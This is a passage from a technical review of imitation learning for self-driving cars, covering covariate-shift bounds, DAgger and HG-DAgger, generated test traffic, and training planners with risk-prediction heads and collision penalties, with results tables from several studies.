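Jeon and colleagues probed driving policies, including a behaviour-cloned one trained on up to about 80,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. The probe used the network's features to predict which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. To account for information already in the input, they compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw input. The advantage of the network's features grew until the policy had trained on about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off. It was largest for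 easy cases, such as vehicles going straight, and much smaller for turning vehicles.

With more training data, the policies became better at disregarding distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, where mistakes matter most, they registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers replaced a wrong internal prediction with a correct one, the planned path that a second probe decoded from the network usually became safer. This suggests that late or wrong predictions are one cause of unsafe plans. It is only a modest step towards safer driving, because the improvement appeared in the decoded plan and not in a completed drive.

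Jeon and colleagues looked for future positions, from which one could calculate a distance to collision, but not for that distance itself. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to the question. It leaves the weights of UniAD, VAD and a third network, DriveTransformer, unchanged and pairs each network's internal features with its later collisions and rule violations. One of its measures is how many seconds before the event a warning comes, counted as zero if there is no warning.

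Even a probe that always gave early warning would not prove that the policy keeps a margin, because a network can encode information without using it to steer. Jaeger and colleagues saw this in TransFuser, which also outputs a map of the road as a training aid. In one scene, the map was quite accurate, but the network's planned path led into the opposite lane.

### How one mistake leads to more

A policy that responds to the right things can still lose its safety margin through covariate shift, when its own mistakes lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell as an upper limit on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert it imitates. This limit grows with the square of the length of the drive.

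The square arises in a model that divides a drive into *T* steps. At each step, the policy makes a mistake with probability *e* if it is in a situation the demonstrator might have been in. The penalty for a step is 1 if the car is closer to a hazard than the demonstrator would be, and 0 otherwise.

1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *e*.
2. After that mistake, the car is somewhere the demonstrator never went. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs *T* − *t* + 1.
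3. Adding up the possible starting points gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For long drives this is about half of *eT*². At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving has 1,200 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the formula allows an average of up to 72 bad steps, or 3.6 seconds. Over two minutes it allows up to 288. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples this limit because there are twice as many chances to make a mistake and, on average, twice as much driving left after one.

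If the demonstrator also gives the correct action for situations the policy itself reaches, and the policy trains on those labels until its error rate there is also *e*, a mistake no longer leads to situations it hasn't trained on. The policy then makes about *eT* mistakes, which is 0.12 in one minute and 0.24 in two. The standard method of this kind is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the policy drives, the demonstrator labels the situations it encounters, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset.

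The limit of *eT* depends on the expert being able to correct each mistake in a few steps. If a mistake takes *c* steps to correct, the total is *ceT*, and if nobody can correct it, *c* may be as large as the number of steps left in the drive. The margin makes most mistakes correctable. A car that drifts 10 m too close on a motorway can drop back again, provided it has not already hit the car ahead.

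### Why the square is only a worst case

Many cloned policies return to normal after a mistake. If the policy in the example takes an average of one second, or 20 steps, to recover, a minute's driving has about 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 bad steps. This is 20 times as many as for a learner with perfect correction, but only a thirtieth of the worst case. The number of bad steps grows in proportion to the length of the drive, rather than to its square as in the worst case.

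The formula can also be too reassuring, because it treats an action as either right or wrong. A steering angle or a braking force is almost always slightly off. Counted strictly, *e* would then be close to 1 and the limit would be useless, so what matters is whether the small errors build up or die away. Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the car's distance from the demonstrator's path, let the policy add a new error of η at every step, and let *k* be the factor by which the existing distance grows or shrinks:

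$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t + \eta$$

With η = 1 cm, the car's distance from the demonstrator's path after ten seconds (200 steps) depends almost entirely on *k*. At *k* = 0.9 the policy steers back toward the path, and the distance settles at 10 cm. At *k* = 1 it does not correct past errors, and the car ends up 2 m away. At *k* = 1.01 each error makes the next slightly worse, and the car ends up 6.3 m away. All three policies could have the same small error on the demonstrator's path. Only training data from beside that path, or a test in which the policy drives, would distinguish them.

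### How much the demonstrations cover

Kieto's study, published in September 2026, looked at the effect of demonstrations that cover more situations. Its policy has 1.36 million parameters and drives from camera images, lidar, its own motion and points along the lane. The demonstrations grew in three stages. According to Kieto, a policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving could follow the road but collided in roughly one in ten test drives. Its mistakes were concentrated in situations with little data. The second stage added several hours of more varied recordings, and the third used a program that collected demonstrations systematically.

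That program visited every possible starting point on two small town maps and worked out which turns were available at the next junction. It moved the car up to 25 cm sideways, rotated it by up to 3°, and then let CARLA's autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It kept the recording only if the autopilot had made a turn that was still needed. This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours of driving.

The resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes not in the training data, and handled a curved multi-lane road in a new town. It also sometimes steered back after leaving the road, although its demonstrations contained only the small starting offsets. So *k* seems to have been below 1 over a wider range than the data covered.

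This is encouraging but weak evidence. Kieto observed these drives without logging them as a benchmark, and did not train the same policy on different amounts of coverage for comparison. The policy received lane positions from the simulator's map, which may explain much of its success in the new town. Its camera images also showed the markers drawn on the road during data collection.

The study has a more basic limitation for safety margins, because the car was alone on the road. The autopilot ignored traffic lights and drove at a fixed 18 mph (29 km/h), and only 2% of the training samples included any braking. Systematic collection covered the turns evenly, but 89% of the samples in those recordings were still straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching a junction or leaving it. A developer who collected one hazard per recording would likewise get mostly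 ordinary driving.

### Testing a planner with generated traffic

Ordinary recordings rarely test a margin, so researchers can change how the other vehicles behave. Du (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, did this with the driver model of Kolekar and colleagues, starting from four-second scenes of city traffic recorded by Lyft.

In each scene, the vehicles nearest to the tested car follow their recorded paths, but the driver model controls their speeds. Each one can drive cautiously or aggressively, so *M* vehicles have 2<sup>M</sup> combinations. The program tries them all and selects the one that brings the vehicles closest together and causes the most accidents. The result is more plausible than vehicles swerving into the car, because each one still drives as a human might.

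Du tested a planner trained to imitate the recorded drivers. Its training included practice at returning to the recorded path after its own errors, which should reduce covariate shift. In the generated scenes, it often failed to respond to a vehicle approaching from behind. Du then retrained it for two hours on demonstrations altered so that the driver speeds up when a vehicle approaches from behind. The table compares both versions with Urban Driver, an earlier planner from Lyft, in 1,250 scenes of each kind. The last column counts scenes in which the risk perceived by the driver model exceeded a fixed level.

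| Planner | Scenes | Rear collisions | Other collisions | High perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Recorded | 1 | 0 | 71 |
| Urban Driver | Generated | 8 | 0 | 71 |
| Du's planner | Recorded | 1 | 0 | 56 |
| Du's planner | Generated | 7 | 1 | 60 |
| Du's planner, retrained | Recorded | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Du's planner, retrained | Generated | 5 | 0 | 111 |

All three planners looked equally safe in the recorded scenes, but each showed a weakness in the generated ones. This is a good reason to test planners on generated scenes, even though there were few crashes.

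The retraining is less clearly an improvement. Rear collisions in the generated scenes fell from seven to five, which could be chance, while scenes with high perceived risk rose from 60 to 111. Du's explanation is that the planner now drives closer to the vehicle in front, which increases the rear margin but reduces the front one. No front collisions occurred in these short scenes, so the collision counts don't reflect the smaller front margin. Also, under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver behind is responsible for keeping the rear gap.

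Du attributes the original passivity to causal confusion, but did not test this by changing only the approaching vehicle. In the recordings, the driver behind nearly always slows down in time, so the driver in front seldom needs to react. A simpler explanation may be that the planner has few such reactions to copy.

Other drivers keep margins too, and *CounterScene* (2026) makes use of this. It identifies the vehicle whose behaviour keeps a recorded scene safe and reduces that vehicle's margin until a crash results. In one recording, a driver on a side road gives way and leaves the recorded car enough room to pass. The recorded driver's labels show an uneventful journey at normal speed. A policy that copies these labels is safe as long as everyone else gives way, but the labels do not show that its safety depends on this.

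### Correction by human takeover

DAgger needs an expert to label the situations that the learner reaches, which is awkward for a person in a moving car. In one common version, a weighted coin toss decides at each instant whether the car follows the human's action or the policy's. Human drivers notice that the car does not respond properly to them and may oversteer or change how they drive, which makes the labels worse.

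In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives until a supervising human driver judges the situation unsafe. The driver then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. The method adds only the driver's actions during these recoveries to the training data, then retrains the policy before the next round.

The HG-DAgger experiments used a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 m. The policy received positions and distances directly, so it did not have to interpret camera images. All versions began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and received up to 10,000 more over five rounds. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times in about a kilometre. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger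 policy did neither. These numbers are too small to rank DAgger against HG-DAgger, but the behaviour-cloned policy's six departures fit the theory.

Takeovers can also weaken false cues. If a car refuses to restart at a green light and the supervisor presses the accelerator, the dataset gains an example of accelerating from a standstill. Takeovers also provide more information about margins than ordinary driving does, because each one marks a moment when a person found the situation unacceptable.

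Kelly and colleagues used those moments to learn a risk threshold. Their policy consists of several neural networks trained on the same task. When the networks disagree, the situation is probably unlike the training data. Their measure of disagreement, which they call doubt, is

$$d(o) = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(\mathrm{Var}_j(o)\big)^2}$$

where *o* is what the policy observes and Var<sub>j</sub> is the variance among the networks' values for output *j*, here steering angle or speed. The program records the doubt each time the supervisor takes over. The threshold τ is the average over the last quarter of these takeovers, when the policy was closest to its final form.

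In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre, and left the road 20 times as often, when it started from a situation with doubt above τ as when it started below. Tripling the threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and cutting it to a third marked safe areas as dangerous. The supervisor's judgement had therefore set the threshold at a useful level, without anyone choosing a number in advance.

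Crossing the threshold signals that a more conservative controller should take over, but Kelly and colleagues did not build that controller, and the threshold does not make the policy itself more careful. The doubt also measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which is only loosely related to how close a collision is. An empty road with strange markings could raise the doubt, but a familiar habit of following too closely would not.

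Causal confusion could make the threshold ineffective. Networks trained on the same recordings may all learn to hold their present speed, and their outputs would still agree when the car in front begins to brake. Takeovers would correct this only if the situation arose during training and the supervisor intervened in time. Reinforcement learning also trains a policy in situations that the policy itself creates. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) does this with simulated traffic built from real recordings. However, reinforcement learning needs a reward that defines what counts as too close.

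## Training a policy to predict risk as well as act

Many developers try to supply the missing information about danger by training the network on a second task. The network outputs both a plan and an estimate of risk, such as the time to collision with each nearby car, and training compares that estimate with a risk target. Researchers call this an auxiliary task because the car can drive without the estimate. They expect that a network that has learned to estimate danger will also plan more safely.

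### Two outputs from shared features

Such a network has a shared part, which turns the sensor data into a set of numbers *z* called features, and two smaller parts called heads. The planning head *g* turns the features into a path, and the risk head *h* turns them into a risk estimate. With *a* as the command label and *y* as the risk target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}\big(g(z), a\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}\big(h(z), y\big)$$

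where λ sets how much the second task counts. The features receive a gradient from both terms:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}}{\partial z} + \lambda\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}}{\partial z}$$

The planning head receives a gradient only from the first term, because the second does not contain the plan.

A policy that matches the labels in steady car-following by holding its speed may have no features for how fast the gap is closing. Training a risk head to predict time to collision gives the policy a reason to learn those features, since the prediction requires the closing speed. The planning head then only has to learn how much weight to give them, which probably takes fewer examples than learning to extract the closing speed from camera images.

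But the planning head may still give the predicted risk no weight. Suppose the front car brakes and the gap closes at 8 m/s. The risk head outputs a 90% chance of collision, which matches the target, so the risk loss is close to zero. The planning head still holds the same speed. The risk loss cannot correct this, because it does not depend on the planned path. Only the imitation loss can, and the training data contains few frames of this kind.

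The two gradients can also pull the features in opposite directions. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this conflict with risk labels that follow a fixed order of priority, with moving hazards first, then stationary obstacles, then traffic rules. The paper presents these labels as a more compact signal than a full three-dimensional description of the scene.

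A planner can contain usable information about a coming collision and still drive into it. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate monitor that predicts whether a planner's plan will end in a collision, without changing the planner's weights. The monitor uses the planner's internal features and its outputs, including where the planner expects other road users to go relative to its own plan. In the closed-loop simulator NeuroNCAP, the planner UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs, even with its own step for moving the plan away from predicted collisions. When the car braked to a standstill at each high-risk alarm, the rate fell to 23.7%. NeuroNCAP puts hazards on a collision course, so this result does not show how often the alarm would stop a car needlessly in ordinary traffic.

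Some designers give the planner the risk estimate as an input instead. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds a collision-risk score to the inputs of TransFuser++ (TF++), the successor to TransFuser, and trains the planner for five more epochs. The plan can then depend directly on the score, to a degree learned in training.

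### Where the risk targets come from

A recording in which nothing went wrong does not directly show how dangerous the situation was, so the designer has to define the risk that the policy should predict. One option is to simulate actions the driver did not take. The planner *Drive-JEPA* (2026) proposes several paths for each scene, and a simulator replays the recorded traffic to find which of their waypoints would lead to a collision. The network learns to predict those collisions as an auxiliary task.

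*WTR-Drive* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extended this design. It trains the policy to predict, for each of 32 candidate paths, whether the path would cause an at-fault collision or too short a time to collision, which road user would be involved, and in which half-second it would first happen. These targets supply some of what a command label leaves out by identifying which alternatives would have been dangerous, provided other drivers would have behaved as they did in the recording.

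WTR-Drive scored 94.66 on NAVSIM, against 93.70 for Drive-JEPA, but the two differ in more than their risk targets. Xing and colleagues included the risk targets in every variant they trained, and they acknowledge that their results do not isolate the targets' contribution. A separate head, trained on the simulator's scores, chooses the path, and the risk heads play no part in that choice.

A driver's reactions can also serve as a training target. *READ* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a risk field, which gives a risk value to each place around the car at eight moments over the next four seconds. The targets are high off the road and wherever another vehicle will be, and zero along the path the driver took. Another target compares the driver's path with the path the car would have taken at constant velocity. In the earlier example, the driver slowed from 10 m/s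 to 7 m/s and covered 25.5 m in three seconds instead of 30 m, so the place 30 m ahead receives a risk target based on the 4.5 m difference. READ divides this difference by a typical large value from the training data and caps the result at 1.

This target relies on drivers correcting their course when something worries them. It has the same ambiguity as the command label, since slowing for a red light and slowing for a child both give 4.5 m. The zero target along the driven path is a more serious problem for safety margins, because if the recorded driver follows 5 m behind a lorry, training treats that position as safe.

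Adding READ's field to two planners, with the rest of each planner unchanged, slightly raised their NAVSIM scores. TransFuser's score rose from 84.0 to 84.6, and the score of a planner based on Drive-JEPA rose from 89.1 to 90.0. Their time-to-collision subscores rose by 0.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. In both planners, the field affected the plan only through the shared features.

### RaSc and time to collision

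*Risk-Aware Self-Consistent Imitation Learning for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Li and Wang, 2024) reports the clearest early test of training a planner to predict risk as well as act. The test used the nuPlan driving recordings. The planner, called RaSc, receives a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. It outputs six possible plans for the next eight seconds and six possible paths for every other road user. A further output head predicts the time to collision between pairs of road users one second ahead.

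The targets come from the recorded trajectories, so they reflect the margin that the driver's action produced. For example, suppose a car at 20 m/s is 40 m behind another at 15 m/s. If the driver holds that speed, after one second the gap is 35 m and the time to collision is 7 s. If the driver instead brakes at 2 m/s², after one second the gap is 36 m, the closing speed is 3 m/s and the time to collision is 12 s.

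For each pair, the head outputs a probability *p* that the time to collision will be below ten seconds and an estimate τ of the time itself. With τ\* as the time from the recording, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ttc}} = L_{\text{cls}}\big(p,\, \sigma(10 - \tau^*)\big) + \mathbb{1}[\tau^* < 10]\; L_{\text{reg}}(\tau, \tau^*)$$

The logistic function σ turns the recorded time into a target between 0 and 1. The target is 0.95 for the driver who holds the speed and 0.12 for the one who brakes. *L*<sub>cls</sub> is a form of cross-entropy that gives easy cases less weight. *L*<sub>reg</sub> is a smooth version of the absolute error and applies only to times below ten seconds. Pairs near the car get more weight.

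These targets can be calculated from the recorded trajectories, so a network trained on paths alone could in principle work them out. RaSc is trained to predict them explicitly, for every pair of road users and not only the pairs that include the car. A scene with the car and 20 other road users has 210 pairs, so RaSc can also learn from the margins that other drivers kept.

Like time to collision, the targets also miss the risk of following another car closely at the same speed, and are zero in that case. RaSc learns to predict poor margins if most recorded drivers keep them.

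### Tying the estimate to the plan

RaSc adds to the basic design a consistency term that compares the estimate with the plan. This term uses the same loss, but replaces the human time τ\* with the time to collision implied by the network's own plan and its predicted paths for other road users.

Suppose the recorded driver kept a margin of 7 s and the network's plan would leave 3 s. The risk target pulls the estimate towards 7 s, and the consistency term pulls it towards 3 s. Both losses can reach zero only if the plan also leaves 7 s, so together they favour the human driver's margin. The consistency term alone favours no margin, since its loss is also zero when the plan leaves 2 s and the estimate is 2 s.

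The plan is unreliable early in training, so Fan and colleagues start the weight of the consistency term at zero and raise it gradually to 9.0. About a fifth of the way through training, it passes the weight on the human times, which is fixed at 3.0.

RaSc also uses consistency to decide which examples to train on more. A plan that is close to the recorded path but would scrape a parked car has a low imitation loss, but its time to collision may differ sharply from the estimate. In the last fifth of training, RaSc keeps all examples with such a mismatch and skips some of those where plan and estimate agree. This raised the planner's driving score from 85 to 86, whereas choosing examples by imitation loss lowered it to 83.

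The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn. In these closed-loop tests, other road users repeat their recorded movements. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Collision score, hard scenes | Time-to-collision score, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87 | 82 | 82 | 77 |
| With risk targets | 93 | 88 | 85 | 80 |
| With consistency term | 95 | 89 | 88 | 81 |
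| With selection of examples | 97 | 92 | 90 | 85 |

The risk targets alone account for six of the ten points gained in the collision score, and three of the eight gained in hard scenes. So an auxiliary task can improve driving even though nothing makes the plan follow the risk estimate. Each result is a single figure without error bars, but all show an improvement. The time-to-collision score is a weak test of caution because it requires only that the time stay above 0.95 s.

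More accurate risk predictions did not always go with better driving. When Fan and colleagues had the network predict time to collision half a second ahead, it found 86% of the pairs that would be within ten seconds of colliding, and the driving score was 84. When it predicted one second ahead, which is harder, it found only 71% of the pairs, but the driving score was 86. Fan and colleagues think the network learns more from a moderately difficult prediction.

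RaSc did less well when other vehicles reacted to it, with a driving score of 75 on the main test set against 77 for PlanTF, a learned planner without risk targets. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the simulated vehicles, which follow a simple rule and do not behave like the recorded drivers. If that is right, the network's risk estimates depend on other people driving as they did in the data.

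Even the full version sometimes chose plans that were dangerous according to its own predictions. Fan and colleagues added a check that rejects a plan if it leaves the road or if its time to collision with any predicted path falls below one second. The car then takes another of its six plans, or brakes hard if none passes. This raised the driving score from 86 to 91 with replayed traffic and from 75 to 86 with reacting traffic. Some of that gain comes from rejecting plans that leave the road.

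### DRiF and ranked places

Time to collision has a natural unit, but most other measures of danger do not. Nobody can say whether a place near a cyclist has a risk of 0.6 or 0.8, but it is much easier to say that the place is riskier than an empty lane. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network called DRiF to rank places by risk.

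A program generates the order from the simulator's records in four steps.

1. It picks 300 places around the car in each frame. Half are chosen because they matter for the plan, such as places on the car's future path or on another vehicle's. The rest are random places in lanes the car can reach.
2. It assigns each place to a class. The riskiest class contains places where the car and another road user would be at the same moment. Next come places that both would cross at different moments, and then places that another road user will occupy.
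3. It compares pairs of places. The one in the riskier class ranks higher, and within a class a numerical score decides.
4. It drops pairs that are too close to call.

Let *r̂*<sub>i</sub> and *r̂*<sub>j</sub> be the network's risk values for two places, and let *y* be +1 if the first is riskier and −1 if the second is. The ranking loss for the pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - y\,(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)\big)$$

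where γ is the difference the network should reach. With γ = 1 and values of 0.4 and 0.1 in the correct order, the loss is 0.7. It falls to zero once the values differ by at least 1.

Adding 5 to every risk value would leave this loss unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between values. The network therefore doesn't have to fit arbitrary numbers, but this also limits what DRiF can learn about a safety margin. The ranking can indicate that a place 10 m behind a lorry is riskier than one 30 m behind it, but not whether either is too close. The designers also still set the rules for the ranking, including the order of the classes and the thresholds for entering them.

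Tian and colleagues tested DRiF against TF++ on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. They trained each network once on single frames and once on four successive frames. Efficiency is the car's average speed relative to the traffic around it.

| Network | Frames | Driving score | Routes with a collision | Collisions per km | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 1 | 84.41 | 20.45% | 2.71 | 240.76 |
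| DRiF | 1 | 85.21 | 25.45% | 2.86 | 243.86 |
| TF++ | 4 | 85.65 | 22.73% | 2.76 | 246.69 |
| DRiF | 4 | 88.78 | 15.91% | 1.96 | 252.20 |

With four frames, DRiF had collisions on 35 routes instead of 50. Its relative speed rose slightly, so slower driving does not explain the drop. A later section covers whether fewer collisions at a higher speed amount to more caution.

With one frame, the number of routes with a collision rose from 45 to 56. Tian and colleagues attribute DRiF's advantage to the risk targets, but the single-frame result does not fit that explanation well. Perhaps the network needs several frames to learn the ranking, which depends on how other vehicles will move, because one image shows little about motion. The differences may also be partly due to chance. If the routes were independent samples, the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about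 eight routes, so the gain of 15 and the loss of 11 are both less than two standard deviations from zero. The two networks drove the same routes, which should reduce the variation, but differences between training runs with different random starts could increase it.

The form of the target seems to matter. When Tian and colleagues trained the four-frame network to reproduce the numerical risk scores themselves, its driving score was 85.41, no better than TF++'s 85.65. The content of the ranking also mattered. The driving score was 86.29 when the ranking used only the class for places that other road users will occupy, and 87.77 when it used only the other two classes.

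### What the missing risk branch took with it

One experiment appears to show a far larger effect from risk prediction. When Tian and colleagues removed DRiF's risk branch, the driving score fell by about 26 points, from 88.78 to 62.40.

That is hard to believe, because TF++ has no risk branch and scores 85.65. Removing the branch must also have removed something else, and DRiF's training schedule suggests what it was.

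DRiF trains in two stages of 30 epochs each. In the first stage, the network learns to detect objects, label parts of the image and estimate depth. The second stage drops those tasks and trains the network to plan, map the road and rank risk together. The map labels leave out vehicles and pedestrians, so without the risk branch, planning would be the only second-stage task that involves moving road users, and the network may gradually lose what it learned about them in the first stage.

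| Second stage of training | Risk branch | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Without object detection and related tasks | No | 62.40 |
| Without object detection and related tasks | Yes | 88.78 |
| With object detection and related tasks | Yes | 88.88 |
| With object detection and related tasks | No | Not reported |

The experiment in the last row would settle the question, because the network keeps its detection tasks and loses only the risk ranking. The nearest substitute is the four-frame TF++, which would put the benefit of the ranking at about 3 points. The third row fits this reading. Object detection adds almost nothing once the network is trained to rank risk, presumably because it must locate other road users to rank the places around them.

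The ranking can evidently replace ordinary perception tasks in the second stage, which is useful. But the 62.40 is weak evidence about whether a network needs to learn about danger in particular, because any task that kept information about moving road users in the features might have prevented most of the fall.

### Risk labels from real collisions

RaSc and DRiF take their targets from driving in which the demonstrator stayed safe. Unlike ordinary recordings, dashcam videos of real collisions show the outcome that the margin was meant to prevent. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026), in *BADAS-3.0*, used such videos to train a network with one billion parameters. The network takes two seconds of video, and its outputs include six possible paths for the next 6.4 seconds and the risk of a collision.

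The risk task uses 1.88 million short dashcam clips. Each has a label for whether a collision follows and a collision probability from an earlier network that specialised in predicting collisions. The clips don't record the car's path, so the policy learns paths from one set of videos and risk from another. No training example includes both a danger label and how a careful driver responded to the danger.

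Goldshmidt and colleagues first trained the network to predict paths, then trained it for 25,000 steps to predict both paths and risk. For comparison, they trained a copy from the same starting point on paths alone for the same number of steps. The average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six candidate paths fell from 1.225 m to 1.209 m with the risk task and to 1.208 m without it.

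They conclude that the risk task does not harm path prediction, but it does not reduce path error either. Path error may be the wrong measure, however, because plans with equal errors can leave very different safety margins. They also added the risk task only after the network had learned a good deal about paths.

A second experiment tests safety more directly. Goldshmidt and colleagues collected videos of 100 real collisions and near-misses and cut each one at the last moment when the driver could still have avoided the collision. For 89 of them, they also cut an earlier clip that ended before the hazard was visible. To pass, a planner had to stay clear of the other road users in the later clip and avoid braking hard or swerving in the earlier one.

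When the car took the path that the network ranked first, it passed 20.2% of the pairs, or 18 out of 89. The network learned this ranking by imitation, so it favours the path closest to the one the driver would have taken. Goldshmidt and colleagues point out that this training does not reward safety, since the network learns to copy a driver who crashed as closely as one who braked. They then froze the network and trained a small selector to choose among the same six paths, using recordings in which they could check each path for collisions. The pass rate rose to 39.3%, or 35 pairs, with no increase in false alarms. The people who drove the recorded cars passed 44.9%.

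The network therefore already had a safe path among its six candidates in at least 17 more pairs than it passed. It also had a risk head that predicted collisions well on several public datasets. Yet it did not choose the safe path in those pairs until a further round of training rewarded that choice. The selector takes each path, its features and the risk estimate as inputs, so the experiment does not show how much the risk estimate contributed.

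### Risk described in words

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can describe a danger before it recommends an action. This seems to directly address the weakness of a command label, because the training text can include the reason for slowing down.

In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues focused on hazards that are not yet visible. For example, if the car ahead brakes for no apparent reason, there may be an obstacle in front of it. They collected 523 driving scenes in which such a clue appears, typically 1.63 seconds before the hazard. For each scene, experts summarised the clue and the hazard, and language models expanded the summary into a chain of five steps. The steps are to describe the scene, identify the clue, state the likely danger, suggest a response and give a command such as "slow down and keep lane". Other models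 checked the chains, and the experts then checked a tenth of them. PR-Reasoner is a model trained on these chains.

They also tested how much a model improves when the prompt asks it to reason, without any training. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, using the experts' account of each scene. The risk score measures whether the answer names the right hazard and explains it correctly, and the action score measures whether the advice is safe, efficient and specific enough for a car to carry out.

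| Method | InternVL3.5-4B: risk | InternVL3.5-4B: action | Qwen3-VL-8B: risk | Qwen3-VL-8B: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for risk, then action | 0.269 | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Prompt asks for scene, risk, action | 0.329 | 0.290 | 0.346 | 0.549 |
| Prompt asks for scene, clue, risk, action | 0.291 | 0.504 | 0.359 | 0.595 |
| PR-Reasoner, trained on the chains | 0.368 | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.807 |

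Asking both models to describe the scene first improved their descriptions of the risk but made their recommended actions worse. The test set has only about 78 scenes, and the risk scores have an uncertainty of about ±0.09, so the gains in risk description could be noise. InternVL's action score fell from 0.444 to 0.290, which is too large a drop to dismiss as noise.

Training improved the actions far more than the descriptions. In scenes with a hidden hazard at a crossing or junction, Qwen's action score rose from 0.559 to 0.754, while its risk score even fell from 0.406 to 0.291. This breakdown includes training scenes, so it reflects what the model learned rather than how well it handles new scenes. The actions probably improved more because slowing down and staying in lane suit many hazards, so a model can recommend them without knowing which hazard is present. Such advice may be adequate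 in these scenes, but it does not provide a safety margin suited to the particular hazard.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the training helps a planner that outputs a path. They gave a small planner the car's own motion and internal features from either the original Qwen model or PR-Reasoner. On part of NAVSIM, the planner scored 67.13 with the original model's features and 71.09 with PR-Reasoner's. The time-to-collision subscore rose from 85.35 to 87.95. Progress along the route also rose, so the planner did not gain its margin by driving less far. The test was open-loop. It also did not include a model trained on the same scenes without the risk descriptions, so some of the gain may come from training on driving video in general.

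*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examines whether plans depend on the written reasoning. In one experiment, a model first learned to write its reasoning, and a planning module then learned to produce a path from the original input and that reasoning. The system planned well when the input included certain prior information as text. When the researchers trained the same system without that information, it planned far worse, although it still had its own reasoning.

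## Training a policy to avoid unsafe actions

A network can predict danger accurately and still plan a path into it. Developers can instead judge the safety of the plan itself during training, so that the policy becomes less likely to choose dangerous paths. This judgement usually comes from a hand-written rule, such as a ban on colliding with other road users or leaving the road. The methods below are ordered by how much they add to the demonstrations, from one extra term in the loss to a simulator in which the policy can crash.

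### Penalties for collisions and leaving the road

Fernandez Pinto and Gilles (2022), in *Enhanced Behavioral Cloning with Environmental Losses for Self-Driving Vehicles*, added two penalties to ordinary imitation. Their network receives a picture of the scene from above and the car's recent motion, and predicts six positions over the next three seconds. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + K_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{social}} + K_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{road}}$$

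where MSE is the mean squared error against the human path. The social term surrounds each road user with a bell-shaped cost that falls with distance. The road term depends on the distance *d* to the edge of the road. While the predicted position is on the road, it is exp(−*d*²/*k*), and beyond the edge the cost rises with distance.

After observing how drivers behave, the researchers chose *k* so that the penalty falls by 90% one metre from the edge. Suppose a driver keeps 1 m from the kerb. A predicted path half a metre closer gets a penalty of 0.56, and one half a metre farther away gets 0.006, although the squared error is the same for both. The penalty therefore separates the two kinds of error that squared error treated alike in the cyclist example. It also applies before contact, so the training data need not include crashes.

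They trained and tested the network on nuScenes. For each predicted path, they measured how far the car's outline overlapped other road users or ground outside the road.

| Training loss | Squared error | Overlap with road users | Overlap with off-road ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.069 | 0.520 m² | 1.861 m² |
| With social penalty | 1.045 | 0.439 m² | 1.882 m² |
| With road penalty | 0.983 | 0.490 m² | 1.456 m² |
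| With both | 1.040 | 0.479 m² | 1.440 m² |
| Human driver | – | 0.478 m² | 1.486 m² |

Each penalty reduced the overlap it targeted without making the imitation worse. Adding the road penalty cancelled about half of the social penalty's gain, but results varied with the network's random starting values, so small differences may be due to chance.

The human drivers also have an overlap of 0.478 m² with road users, although they did not crash. This is probably because both the penalty and the overlap measure use road users' positions at the moment of prediction. A driver who follows a moving car soon passes over the place where that car is now. The penalty therefore treats a moving car as a parked one and cannot distinguish a safe following distance from a dangerous one. Fernandez Pinto and Gilles call adding timing a promising next step.

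The weight *K*<sub>1</sub> also affects how much room the network leaves around road users. At values of 1 and above, the network's overlap with road users fell below that of the human drivers, and its imitation error began to rise. A developer can therefore get a larger margin than the demonstrations contain, but has to choose its size.

Newer planners still use such penalties. *DRIFT* (2026) adds one for the road edge because its imitation loss was only weakly sensitive to the edge, and some waypoints on narrow roads fell slightly outside it. The penalty is constant beyond the edge, so it has no gradient there, and only the imitation loss moves those waypoints back onto the road.

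### Learning the cost of alternative paths

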